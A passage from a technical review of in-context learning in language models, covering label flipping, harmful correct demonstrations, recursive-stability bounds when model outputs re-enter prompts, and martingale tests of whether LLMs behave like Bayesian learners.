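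None of the models in these experiments is current. A study from later the same year, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), tested LLaMa and Falcon models with flipped labels over 100 runs. A conventional learning algorithm attaches no prior meaning to the word "positive", so it would learn the flipped task as easily as the normal one. The language models usually did significantly worse on the flipped task, even with the longest prompts tested. These models were still not sensitive enough to labels to behave like learners that rely only on the prompt.

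### Why a larger model might follow noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer an explanation based on a regression model with one layer of linear attention. The inputs vary along several independent directions, and those with more variance have more influence on the labels. Shi and colleagues represent the size of a model by the rank r of its attention matrix, which is the number of directions it can use. They prove that the best model of rank r uses the r directions with the most variance and ignores the rest. For each direction it uses, with variance λ_i, its weight is

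N / ((N + 1)λ_i + λ_1 + … + λ_d),

where N is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt and d the number of directions.

A larger model therefore picks up weaker signals, along with any label noise that happens to line up with them, while a smaller model misses both. Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in a two-layer transformer that learns a classification task, where the number of attention heads measures model size. They also report that tests on Llama models of various sizes agree with the theory.

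The larger model's greater sensitivity to noise does not by itself make it less accurate. We can use their formula to calculate when it does, for random label noise and test prompts as long as the training prompts. Covering an extra direction with variance λ does more harm than good only if the noise variance exceeds (N + 1)λ plus the total variance of the clean labels. For example, if N is 20 and the two directions have variances of 1 and 0.1, the clean labels have a variance of 1.1, so covering the second direction does more harm than good only if the noise variance exceeds 3.2.

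| Variance of the label noise | Change in squared error from covering the weaker direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.063 |
| 1 | −0.043 |
| 4 | +0.016 |

When noise is almost as strong as the signal, the larger model's predictions change more than the smaller model's but are still more accurate. In this setting, the extra sensitivity makes the larger model less accurate than the smaller one only when noise dominates the labels. The threshold could be lower for prompts shorter than those in training. The theory also uses rank to represent model size, but larger language models differ from smaller ones in many other ways. The calculation doesn't cover the flipped-label experiments, because consistently flipping every label isn't random noise.

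### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Flipped labels leave some doubt about what the right answer is. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* by keeping every demonstration correct. They define a demonstration's usefulness as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it, so a correct demonstration has negative usefulness if it raises the expected error.

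Their main experiment uses SST-2 and 32 demonstrations. They edit a sentence to reverse its sentiment and change the label to match. For example, a sentence calling a film wonderful becomes one whose writer "can't say" that the film is wonderful, and its label changes from "positive" to "negative". The queries are either ordinary sentences or sentences edited in the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 runs.

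| Model | Ordinary queries: no demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Edited demonstrations | Edited queries: no demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Edited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
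| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

On ordinary queries, edited demonstrations, which are correct but unusual, reduce Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 66%, far below its score with no demonstrations. Larger models lose much less accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues replace the demonstrations' sentences with neutral facts, such as a statement that the sun rises in the east, Llama-3.1-8B still scores 95.1%. Irrelevant examples therefore change few of its answers, as they should, and the drop to 66% isn't simply due to losing the ordinary examples.

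Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the evidence. This is plausible, because a set made up entirely of edited sentences also fits a simpler rule, "answer the opposite of what the sentiment words suggest", which fails on ordinary sentences. Ordinary demonstrations fit the rule "follow the sentiment words", which fails on edited ones. With ordinary demonstrations, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on edited queries drops from 79.1% to 37.3%. This result is more worrying in practice, because few people would think to remove 32 ordinary, correctly labelled reviews from a prompt.

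It gives another example of stable error. With ordinary demonstrations, Llama-2-70B scores 45.3% on the edited queries, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point over the 100 runs. Without demonstrations, it scores 79.1%. The prompt would therefore rate very well on stability even though it makes the model much less accurate.

Mixing ordinary and edited demonstrations works much better. When 8 of the 32 demonstrations are edited, Qwen2.5-32B scores 100.0% on ordinary queries and 85.2% on edited ones. When 16 are edited, the scores are 100.0% and 90.5%. Both simple rules contradict part of a mixed prompt, so the model has to find a rule that fits all the demonstrations.

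This explanation doesn't fit every model. Edited demonstrations should help with edited queries, but they lower Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 58.2% to 15.8%, much worse than guessing. The smallest Gemma-4 model shows a similar decline. The test set is also small. Scores without demonstrations differ by multiples of 0.9 points, which implies about 110 sentences.

The effects are weaker in logical reasoning, where Qiu and colleagues add distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffle their premises without changing the solutions or answers. With eight such demonstrations, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on hard problems falls from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its 56.5% with no demonstrations. Qwen3.5-27B loses only half a point. When irrelevant numbers are added to 16 word-problem demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy falls from 50.5% to 28.2% on the complex set, while the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter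 versions don't decline.

Larger models are thus more responsive to flipped labels but mostly less disturbed by unusual correct examples. A general tendency for larger models to be more easily distracted can't explain both results. Larger models may instead be better at inferring which rule the whole prompt supports. They would then follow consistently flipped labels because no other rule fits, and be less disturbed by a negated sentence because its label still follows the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative".

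### Predicting success beforehand

A separate program might learn to recognise which sets of demonstrations will work, even if neither correctness nor stability shows this. Wang and colleagues build such a program for five classification datasets, again with Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They run the language model on each training query with 20 random sets, each containing one demonstration per label, and record which sets lead to the right answer.

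They train two kinds of small model on these records. A router predicts a query's difficulty from the query alone, using four levels defined by the same success bands as in the SST-2 table above. A judge takes the query and a set of demonstrations as input and estimates whether the language model will answer correctly. For a new query, the system draws random sets until the judge accepts one, up to 10, 20 or 30 sets depending on the difficulty, and then runs the language model once. For queries in the hardest level, it skips the judge and attaches a warning to the answer.

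The method relies on good sets being common enough to find by chance. If a query succeeds with a share ρ of random sets, the probability that at least one of K sets works is

1 − (1 − ρ)^K.

With ρ = 0.2 and K = 30, this is 99.9%. With ρ = 0.015, a typical value for the hardest queries, it is 36%, and the judge would still have to pick the right set.

| Method | Llama 3-8B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy |
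|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| One random set | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Demonstrations that share words with the query (BM25) | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| Judged sets | 77.6% | 82.9% |

The judge adds 4 to 5 points over a random set, so success is at least partly predictable before the language model runs. Its lead over BM25, a standard search method, is smaller. For Llama, that lead is 2.8 points, or about 21 queries out of 750, since the percentages imply about 150 test queries per dataset.

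Predicting difficulty from the query alone works less well. The router assigns the correct level to between 48.5% and 88.7% of queries, depending on the dataset and model. The highest figure is for Llama on SST-2, where 94.0% of queries are at the easiest level, so always choosing that level would be more accurate. The same is true in five of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the router's mistakes are harmless, because queries at neighbouring levels get similar treatment.

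The system's warnings are usually correct but rare. It flags 2.2% of queries, either because the router rates them too hard or because the judge rejects every set, and 88.3% of the flagged queries belong to the hardest level, which contains queries that fail under nearly every prompt. About 17% of all queries belong to that level on average, so the system flags only around one in eight of them and answers the rest without a warning.

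A judge also applies only to the language model and the kind of prompts that it learned from. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, 25.8% of the queries are in the hardest level for Llama but 9.9% are for Qwen. Changing the pool of demonstrations or the prompt format generally means collecting new records and training the judge again. This approach also requires labelled queries, whereas a sensitivity test needs only repeated runs. It needs the labels to detect stable errors, because repeated runs alone don't show whether a consistent answer is correct.

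## Proofs about models that are given their own predictions as examples

The K/m bound covers prompts that differ in one example. But when a model's answers are added to its prompt as examples, changing one original example can alter every label the model writes afterwards.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, extend the bound to many rounds of such reuse. They conclude that a transformer stays stable over any number of rounds if a constant share of its examples are original. Their argument supports this once we restore a missing term, but the required share is about 90% in a very mild case and 99.996% in a slightly less mild one, far more than simpler loops need.

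### A loop in which the model writes only the labels

The loop starts with m demonstrations from the real data. In each round, m new inputs arrive from the same source as the original ones, and the transformer labels them using the current prompt. In the next prompt, a fraction α of the demonstrations, the real-data fraction, is original and the rest are newly labelled. With m = 100 and α = 0.9, every prompt after the first has 90 original demonstrations and 10 with labels from the model. Labels from earlier rounds drop out, so they affect later prompts only through their influence on subsequent labels.

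When the task is to sort sentences about cooking and films, all the sentences are genuine, and the model supplies only the label, "foo" or "bar", for each one. This setting is easier than many practical ones, because a model that also wrote the sentences might stop producing unusual film reviews. The theorems for in-context learning don't account for that possibility.

The model's weights stay the same throughout this loop, unlike in model collapse, where quality can decline as developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of retraining: developers can restart from the same base model in every generation, so that only the data carry errors forward, or continue from the previous generation's weights, so that both the data and the weights do. In the in-context loop, an error can persist only through the prompt, so deleting the model-written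 examples removes it. Fu and colleagues cover retraining in a general theorem about generative models, then derive separate results for transformers that learn in context.

### Recursive stability

Suppose two copies of the loop start from lists that differ in one demonstration, then receive the same new inputs. Fu and colleagues call a model recursively stable with parameter γ if, for every such pair of lists, the two copies' outputs after i rounds are at most γ apart. The value of γ may depend on i, α and m. The definition doesn't specify a distance measure, which can be the distance between two predictions or, for a model that outputs probabilities, the difference between two distributions.

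Their Theorem 2 bounds γ for the simplified transformer of the single-prompt theorem. Let L be the number of layers and C the per-layer growth factor, (1 + Γ)e^Γ. Here m counts only the demonstrations, so a prompt with its query has 2m + 1 rows. After i rounds, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times

(1 − α)^i C^((i+1)L) / (2m + 1).

With i = 0, this is the single-prompt bound. Each further round multiplies it by (1 − α)C^L. For any fixed number of rounds, the bound still shrinks like 1/m, so the real data serves to keep the accumulated multiplier from growing with the number of rounds.

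The proof tracks s_i, the total difference between the two prompts after i rounds, summed over all rows. It starts at no more than 2. By the single-prompt theorem, the two copies' predictions for any one input differ by at most C^L s_i / (2m + 1). But each copy now labels m inputs, so the differences can add up to m times as much, or just under C^L s_i / 2. The factor of m cancels out because a changed demonstration can slightly affect every new label.

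Only a share 1 − α of these labels enters the next prompt, next to a share α of the original demonstrations. The total difference therefore satisfies, almost exactly,

s_(i+1) ≤ 2α + (1 − α)(C^L / 2) s_i.

### The term that the theorem leaves out

The 2α term accounts for the changed original demonstration, which can return in every round. Fu and colleagues include this term in the appendix but drop it from the theorem. The mistake is easiest to see at α = 1, where every prompt contains only original demonstrations. The two copies still differ in one demonstration, so their predictions can be as far apart as for a single prompt, but the published bound is zero. An unspecified constant can't fix this, since multiplying it by zero still gives zero. The full expression in the appendix gives the correct single-prompt bound at α = 1, 2C^L / (2m + 1).

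Even 2α is only an average. When the loop keeps 90 of the 100 original demonstrations, the changed one contributes up to 2 if it is kept and nothing otherwise. A worst-case bound would have 2 in place of 2α.

Here is the appendix's full bound for Γ = 0.2, six layers and 100 demonstrations. Predictions can differ by at most 2, so a bound above 2 adds no information.

| Rounds | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
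|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 840,000 | 1,100 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With 90% real data, the bound settles at 0.18, less than twice its starting value. The published formula would fall towards zero for any larger α below 1, which would mean that the loop gradually erases the effect of a demonstration that is still in the prompt. Including the missing term changes the limit but not the main conclusion that, with enough real data, the effect of one original example stays of order 1/m over any number of rounds.

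### How much real data the proof requires

The published bound stops growing when (1 − α)C^L is at most 1. Fu and colleagues therefore give α = 1 − C^(−L) as the required fraction when the number of rounds is large, which means the model may label at most one in every C^L demonstrations.

| Γ | Layers | Real-data fraction | Model-labelled demonstrations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0% | all |
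| 0.2 | 6 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 99% | 1 in 98 |
| 1 | 6 | 99.996% | 1 in 25,800 |
| 1 | 12 | over 99.9999% | 1 in 667 million |

The fraction is constant in that it doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but it depends very strongly on the model. At Γ = 1 and six layers, the condition allows no labels from the model in a prompt with fewer than 25,800 demonstrations, which effectively rules out the loop.

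Fu and colleagues argue that depth is typically small in practice, citing retraining studies that use six-layer models. But GPT-2 has at least 12 layers. They also argue that layer normalisation keeps the attention weights small. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors passing through the model, but it does not directly limit the matrix W that Γ measures.

Two corrections change the requirement in opposite directions. The recursion contains C^L/2, where the published condition uses C^L, because the model generates only about half the rows of a prompt. Using the smaller factor lowers the requirement in the mildest case from 90% to 80%. However, the proof also uses Li and colleagues' lemma about attention weights, whose limit is too small by a factor of two. Correcting the lemma raises C^6 from 9.9 to 25. With both corrections, the requirement is 92%.

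A loop with less real data may still be stable. The condition is sufficient, but the proof gives no example of a transformer that needs that much real data. At α = 0.5 the bound is uninformative after four rounds, yet in Fu and colleagues' six-round test on linear functions, the error stayed nearly level when half the data was real.

### Sampling, stability and accumulated shift

Recursive stability compares two copies of the loop, both of which could be wrong. Theorem 3 concerns a separate model, trained by stochastic gradient descent on the examples that exist after i rounds, whose labels are 0 or 1. It bounds the gap between this model's expected loss on real data and its average loss on those examples. The error of the transformer's next answer is outside the theorem's scope.

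Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the bound is the sum of three terms:

- The sampling term, α√(1 − α) · log m / √m, reflects the finite number of examples.
- The stability term, α((1 − α)C^L)^i · log² m / m, comes from recursive stability.
- The shift term, ((1 − (1 − α)^i) / α) · m^(−1/4), measures how far the distribution of the examples has moved from that of the real data over all the rounds.

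The next table sets the omitted constants to 1 and uses 10,000 examples, five rounds, six layers and Γ = 0.2.

| Real-data fraction | Sampling | Stability | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 48 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 13 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.11 |

For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is useless in the first two rows because of the stability term. At 90% real data that term is negligible and the shift dominates. (The appendix again derives the part of the stability term that comes from retained examples, and the final formula again omits it.)

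The shift term gives better support to the claim that any constant fraction is enough. Suppose the model's labels add an error of size d to the distribution in each round. Mixing in real data reduces both the old shift and the new error by a factor of 1 − α. After i rounds, the total is at most

d[(1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^i].

Without real data, the bound on the shift after i rounds is i·d, so the shift can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With 10% real data, the shift never exceeds 9d, and with 50%, it never exceeds d. These bounds place no condition on depth or attention.

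Fu and colleagues bound this sum from above by replacing its first factor of 1 − α with 1. The bound is valid but loose when α is large. At α = 0.9 it overestimates the shift by a factor of ten, and at α = 1 it gives a nonzero shift even though the model has written no labels.

The rate is also slow, because halving the factor m^(−1/4) requires 16 times as many examples. The factor is 0.32 for 100 examples, 0.1 for 10,000, and 0.01 for 100 million.

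It is doubtful that a longer prompt would bring even this improvement. The m^(−1/4) rate comes from an earlier theorem about how closely a transformer matches the true distribution after pretraining, where the number of examples is the amount of training data. The proof applies this theorem by treating each round's mixed data as the distribution the transformer trains on, but the transformer is not retrained in the in-context loop. A fixed model may have a Bayes gap, an error relative to the best possible predictor that more demonstrations need not remove. If so, d could stay the same however long the prompt is. The argument about mixing would still hold, but the m^(−1/4) rate would not.

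### Adding examples without removing any

Another version of the loop keeps every example. Each round adds λm model-labelled examples, so after i rounds there are (1 + iλ)m examples, of which a fraction 1/(1 + iλ) are real. With λ = 1, that fraction falls to 10% after nine rounds. *Context Collapse* (2026), which treats in-context learning and model collapse together, also distinguishes resampled from cumulative data in recursive training. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies of retraining in which keeping the old real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse.

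Fu and colleagues analyse this version in Theorem 4. Without constants, the bound on the separately trained model's gap is

m^(−1/4) log((1 + iλ)m) + i! C^((i+1)L) log((1 + iλ)m) / (m(1 + iλ)²) + i / ((1 + iλ)√m).

The part with m^(−1/4) is the accumulated shift, which increases with λ because real data makes up a smaller share of the collection. The other two parts decrease with λ because a larger collection represents the mixed distribution more accurately. Adding model-written examples makes the trained model's performance on the mixture more predictable but moves the mixture further from the real data distribution. Fu and colleagues infer that the best amount of synthetic data rises as the real dataset gets smaller, since a small dataset has more sampling error to reduce.

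This is a reasonable account of the trade-off, but the formula is not a usable guide to how many synthetic examples to add. With five rounds, six layers, Γ = 0.2 and 10,000 real examples, the increasing and decreasing parts balance when λ is about 67, which would mean adding 670,000 synthetic examples per round. With 1,000 real examples, they balance at λ = 160. At Γ = 0, with 10,000 real examples, the shift is already the larger part when λ is 0, which would mean adding none. The recommendation therefore depends almost entirely on a worst-case constant. In the first case, the bound is also about 3 at the balance point, far above the largest possible gap for losses between 0 and 1.

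### A loop that re-estimates a proportion

A simpler loop shows why a small fraction of real data can be enough. Suppose a model estimates how often a label is 1 from a prompt of 100 labels, of which a share p are 1. It then samples new labels, each of which is 1 with probability p.

With α = 0, the model replaces all 100 labels in every round. The expected share in the next round is p, so the share is a martingale. Random sampling still moves it by up to about 0.05 in a typical round, and later rounds don't tend to reverse the change. If all 100 labels are the same, p becomes 0 or 1 and every later label matches. This eventually happens with certainty, after about 140 rounds on average if p starts at 0.5. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* reports that early work on recursive self-training found the same movement of discrete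 systems toward absorbing states, which a process can't leave.

Because the average share never changes, a loop that starts at 0.60 ends at 1 with probability 0.60 and at 0 with probability 0.40. If we change one original label from 1 to 0, these probabilities become 0.59 and 0.41, so one original example shifts the distribution of the final outcome by only 1/m. Recursive stability limits this influence, but it doesn't prevent drift, and the estimate still ends at 0 or 1 instead of staying near 0.60.

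Now suppose the loop keeps 100α original labels, of which a share p_0 are 1. The next share is

αp_0 + (1 − α) × (share of 1s among the new labels).

Mixing multiplies any existing departure from p_0 by 1 − α. The new labels then add sampling noise. There are 100(1 − α) of them, so the variance of their share is p(1 − p) / (100(1 − α)), and their weight in the mixture multiplies this by (1 − α)². Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the added variance is at most (1 − α)/400. In the long run, the variance V lost through mixing equals the variance gained through sampling, so V is at most the solution of

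V = (1 − α)²V + (1 − α)/400, which is V = (1 − α) / (400α(2 − α)).

The standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.11 for α = 0.1 and 0.04 for α = 0.5. The share fluctuates around p_0 indefinitely and can't get stuck at 0 or 1 as long as the original labels include both.

However, p_0 may be wrong. With α = 0.1, it comes from only ten original labels, so its standard deviation around the true share can be as high as 0.16. Including this error raises the total standard deviation to about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for α = 0.5. Drawing fresh real labels in every round, instead of reusing the same ones, would limit the standard deviation around the true share to 0.11 for α = 0.1 and 0.06 for α = 0.5.

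The proportion loop needs so little real data because it does not enlarge disturbances. If each round multiplies a disturbance by a factor G before mixing, the disturbance shrinks whenever (1 − α)G is below 1. In this loop G is 1, so any positive α works. Theorem 2 in effect sets G to C^L, which assumes that the worst case occurs at every layer in every round and that the changes to all m labels push later predictions in the same direction.

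Fu and colleagues find a similarly mild requirement when they apply their theory to a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes each class by a mean and a spread. Their bound on recursive stability doesn't contain C^L, and it grows with the number of rounds only up to a factor of 1/α, which is 10 when α = 0.1.

Some simple loops still enlarge disturbances, as the earlier predictor that rounds its average and always writes the majority label shows. If it starts with 11 labels, six of them 1, the original share of 1s is 0.545. If half of each later prompt has that share and the model fills the other half with 1s, the overall share is 0.77. Changing one original label from 1 to 0 reverses the majority and lowers the overall share to 0.23, so a difference of 0.09 in the original share becomes a difference of 0.55 in the overall share. With 90% real data, the overall shares are 0.59 and 0.41, so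 the difference still doubles, although neither share can move far from its starting point.

The amount of real data a language model needs therefore depends on whether it reproduces or exaggerates the proportions in its prompt. For retraining, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also finds no universal figure. It reports that loops with only synthetic data are unstable in theory, and that the safe share of synthetic data in mixed loops depends on the task.

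### Drift within a single answer

A language model also reads its own output while writing a single answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit on how often a long answer written this way can remain acceptable. Drift here means the distance between the text so far and the corresponding part of a correct reference answer.

An answer is acceptable if its total distance from the reference stays within a tolerance η. Errors add up, and later tokens can't undo them. At each step, the next token can make the answer unacceptable in two ways. Its error may exceed the whole tolerance by itself, which Majumdar assumes happens with probability at least ε. Or its error may be smaller but still push the total over η when added to earlier errors. For example, if η is 3 and the earlier errors total 2, another error of 2 makes the answer unacceptable.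 Let g_t be the probability of this second kind of failure at step t, and G the sum of g_t over the answer.

The probability that an answer of T tokens is acceptable and that G is at least D is at most e^(−(εT + D)). Setting D to 0 bounds the probability of success by e^(−εT). With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000.

Majumdar also gives a version that averages over the accumulated drift. It states that the probability of success is at most γe^(−εT), where γ is now the square root of the average of e^(−G). But the appendix proves only a weaker limit, γe^(−εT/2). If ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and G is always 2, the stated limit is 14% and the proven one is 22%.

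The exponential decline comes from assuming that every step has at least an ε risk of error, so it may not apply to an answer in which many tokens are almost certain to be right. The rule that errors never cancel also excludes a model that corrects a mistake later in the answer.

Majumdar then considers how far an error spreads. In some tasks, such as writing code, a token depends mainly on nearby tokens. In other tasks, such as writing poetry, it may depend on tokens throughout the text. Majumdar shows that γ is at least e^(−c₁T) for the first kind of task and at most 2e^(−c₂T) for the second, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and presents this as a formal reason why code is more robust than poetry. However, both bounds shrink exponentially as T grows, so they support this conclusion only if c₁ is smaller than c₂, which the result doesn't establish.

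A verifier could limit drift by checking the text at intervals and replacing a faulty beginning with a correct one. After such a reset, the drift is zero and the whole tolerance is available again. Majumdar proves that a perfect verifier never increases g_t or decreases γ. In the numerical example, removing all the drift would raise the proven upper limit on success from 22% to 61%, though the term with ε would stay in the formula. A higher upper limit doesn't guarantee that more answers succeed.

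The verifier must also be able to detect an error from the text written so far. It can often check syntax or matching brackets in code, but it can't determine whether a line suits an unfinished poem. In the labelling loop, checking labels before they enter the next prompt could reduce d, the new error in each round, but again only for tasks where someone can tell which labels are wrong.

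## Experiments that return a model's outputs to its prompt over many rounds

The proofs give an upper limit on how far a model could drift when its own outputs enter its prompt, but measuring the actual drift requires running the loop. In the experiments below, researchers run the loop without inserting errors. Any drift then comes from either a bias in the model or random sampling, and a single run isn't enough to tell which.

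### An urn that moves without a fault

Suppose an urn holds 7 balls marked 1 and 3 marked 0. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a new ball with the same mark. A model follows the same process if it outputs each label with probability equal to that label's frequency in the prompt, then adds the label to the prompt as another example.

The first draw is a 1 with probability 0.7, which raises the share of 1s to 8/11, or 0.727. Otherwise the share falls to 7/11, or 0.636. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.7. The same calculation applies to every later draw, so the expected share stays at 0.7. This is the martingale property, which means that a model's prediction does not change on average when the model adds samples drawn from its own predictions to its prompt.

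Single runs do move, but each new ball counts for less as the urn fills, so each run settles at its own value. The final values have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 11), or about 0.14. Around 90% of runs settle between 0.45 and 0.90, and the 0s end up in the majority in 9% of all runs. One run that goes from 0.7 to 0.5 is therefore not evidence of a fault, but an average of 0.75 over a thousand runs would be, because chance would move that average by only about 0.004.

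The spread across many runs of the loop can also show how much evidence lies behind a probability, provided that the average stays constant. If a Bayesian learner starts with every proportion equally likely and then sees six 1s and two 0s, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.7, and its uncertainty about the true proportion has exactly the distribution of the urn's final values. An urn with 70 ones and 30 zeros gives the same prediction, but its runs have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

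### Testing the martingale property in language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner has when the order of the data carries no information. A model that lacks the property in this setting can't be an exact Bayesian learner, though having it doesn't prove that a model is one.

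The motivating case is a drug trial with 100 patients that is halfway through. The company uses a language model to simulate the remaining 50 patients and decides from the results whether to continue. If the model's average prediction shifts as its simulated patients are added to the prompt, the decision depends on how many it has simulated, although no new evidence has arrived.

The experiments use simpler data: coin flips with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, normally distributed numbers with a variance of 1, and invented patient records that list fever and a diagnosis. The prompts for the coin flips and the numbers contain 20, 50 or 100 values and a statement that the values are independent. Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then continue the list, usually 200 times per setting, though GPT-4 is used in only some of the tests.

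Falck and colleagues compute two statistics from these continuations. One is the average of each continuation's first half minus the average of its second half, which should be near zero. The other measures whether a generated value influences the next value and a later value equally, as it would in the urn. They compare both statistics with the range that covers 95% of results from a Bayesian model sampled in the same way.

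On coin flips, most models largely stay within the range when the continuation is half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations are more frequent when the continuation is twice as long. Falck and colleagues tried a continuation ten times as long only with Llama 2 and Mistral. The violations are then more severe, and the share of 1s keeps rising.

For numbers with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fails even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 departs from the Bayesian reference in the variance of its numbers, which is 0.71. A Bayesian learner's predictions must have a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the known variance of the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fail on the patient records.

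The results for uncertainty are also poor. Falck and colleagues estimate the coin's probability from each continuation and measure the spread of those estimates. Four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrinks more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 is overconfident when it has seen few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 come closer to the expected result. In the drug trial, the company therefore couldn't use the simulated patients to judge how much it would learn from recruiting real ones.

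Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes the problem worse, because the only two tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally do worst. Two models are weak evidence, and GPT-3.5 was the one model that did not clearly fail the martingale test on normally distributed numbers. Training the smaller GPT-3 on similar sequences improved its results, but it still did not pass every time.

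*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies the finding to simulated populations. If each simulated person is added to the prompt before the model generates the next, later people may legitimately differ from earlier ones, as later draws from the urn do. Only a shift in the average over many simulated populations is a fault.

The test also requires a model that can generate its own future data, so it cannot be applied directly to a transformer trained to choose actions from a record of past decisions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) proposes two variants of this model that can generate such data.

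### Whether small violations matter

In their reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian learners but argue that the size of the departure matters more than its existence. They measure the departure in bits of log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the value that came next. Before scoring, they mix the model's probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss per prediction is 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian reference's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's is 0.011 bits higher. For comparison, the best possible predictor of a fair coin has a log loss of 1 bit per flip.

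These predictions are good, but they don't show that the share of 1s would stay stable in a loop. If the correct probability is 0.5 and a model always predicts 0.583, it loses only 0.020 extra bits per label. Suppose the model starts with 256 labels, half of them 1s, and the probability that it writes a 1 is always 0.083 above the current share of 1s. The average share rises to 0.53 after 128 new labels, 0.59 after 512 and 0.70 after 2,560. A small constant bias would therefore produce the pattern that Falck and colleagues found on coin flips, with short continuations mostly passing and long ones failing. Chlon and colleagues' score doesn't measure whether the errors are all in the same direction.

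They trace the effect of order to position encoding, the position information in each token's vector. They train small transformers on coin flips, using four kinds of position encoding and none at all. Without encoding, the variance of predictions across orderings of the flips is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. With encoding, it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not from the architecture.

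That conclusion is too broad. The design of these small models pools information from all positions in a way that makes order irrelevant without the positional encoding. A GPT-style model also gets information about order from its causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones.

Their test on Qwen2.5-7B is more informative. They leave the tokens unchanged but restart the position numbers within each demonstration, which reduces the variance across demonstration orders by a factor of 21. The log loss (here in natural-log units) rises slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first demonstration is the relevant one, the loss rises from 0.12 to 0.66. Position numbers thus account for most of the order effect on this model, but the model needs them for some tasks.

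*Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) derives how such effects build up in longer prompts. If the effect of swapping two neighbouring items fades fast enough with their position, the spread across orders stays bounded. If it fades in proportion to 1/position, the spread grows with the logarithm of the number of items, and if it fades more slowly, the spread grows faster. The theorem doesn't establish which case applies to a given model.

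Removing order effects would not be enough to prevent drift. The predictor described earlier, which always outputs the majority label, drifts even though order does not affect its output. Position encoding may explain why shuffled prompts give different answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why their average drifts.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and record the probability of each option. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities shift for about the first five answers and then level off. Most of this early shift disappears if the prompt already contains five answers that the model gave independently to the question alone. Kim and colleagues also fine-tune models with a penalty on the shift and report less drift on question-answering benchmarks,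 with no loss of accuracy.

Drift here means movement away from the starting probabilities, so an answer can be wrong even without drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a level average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Levelling off also doesn't reverse the early shift, so the settled probabilities may still differ from the model's original ones.

### Loops that discard the original data

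Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, use a loop in which new data replace the old. In one version, the prompt reports the number of heads in 10 coin flips, and GPT-4 predicts the number in another 100. A program uses that prediction as the coin's probability of heads to simulate 10 new flips, and the next prompt reports only the new flips.

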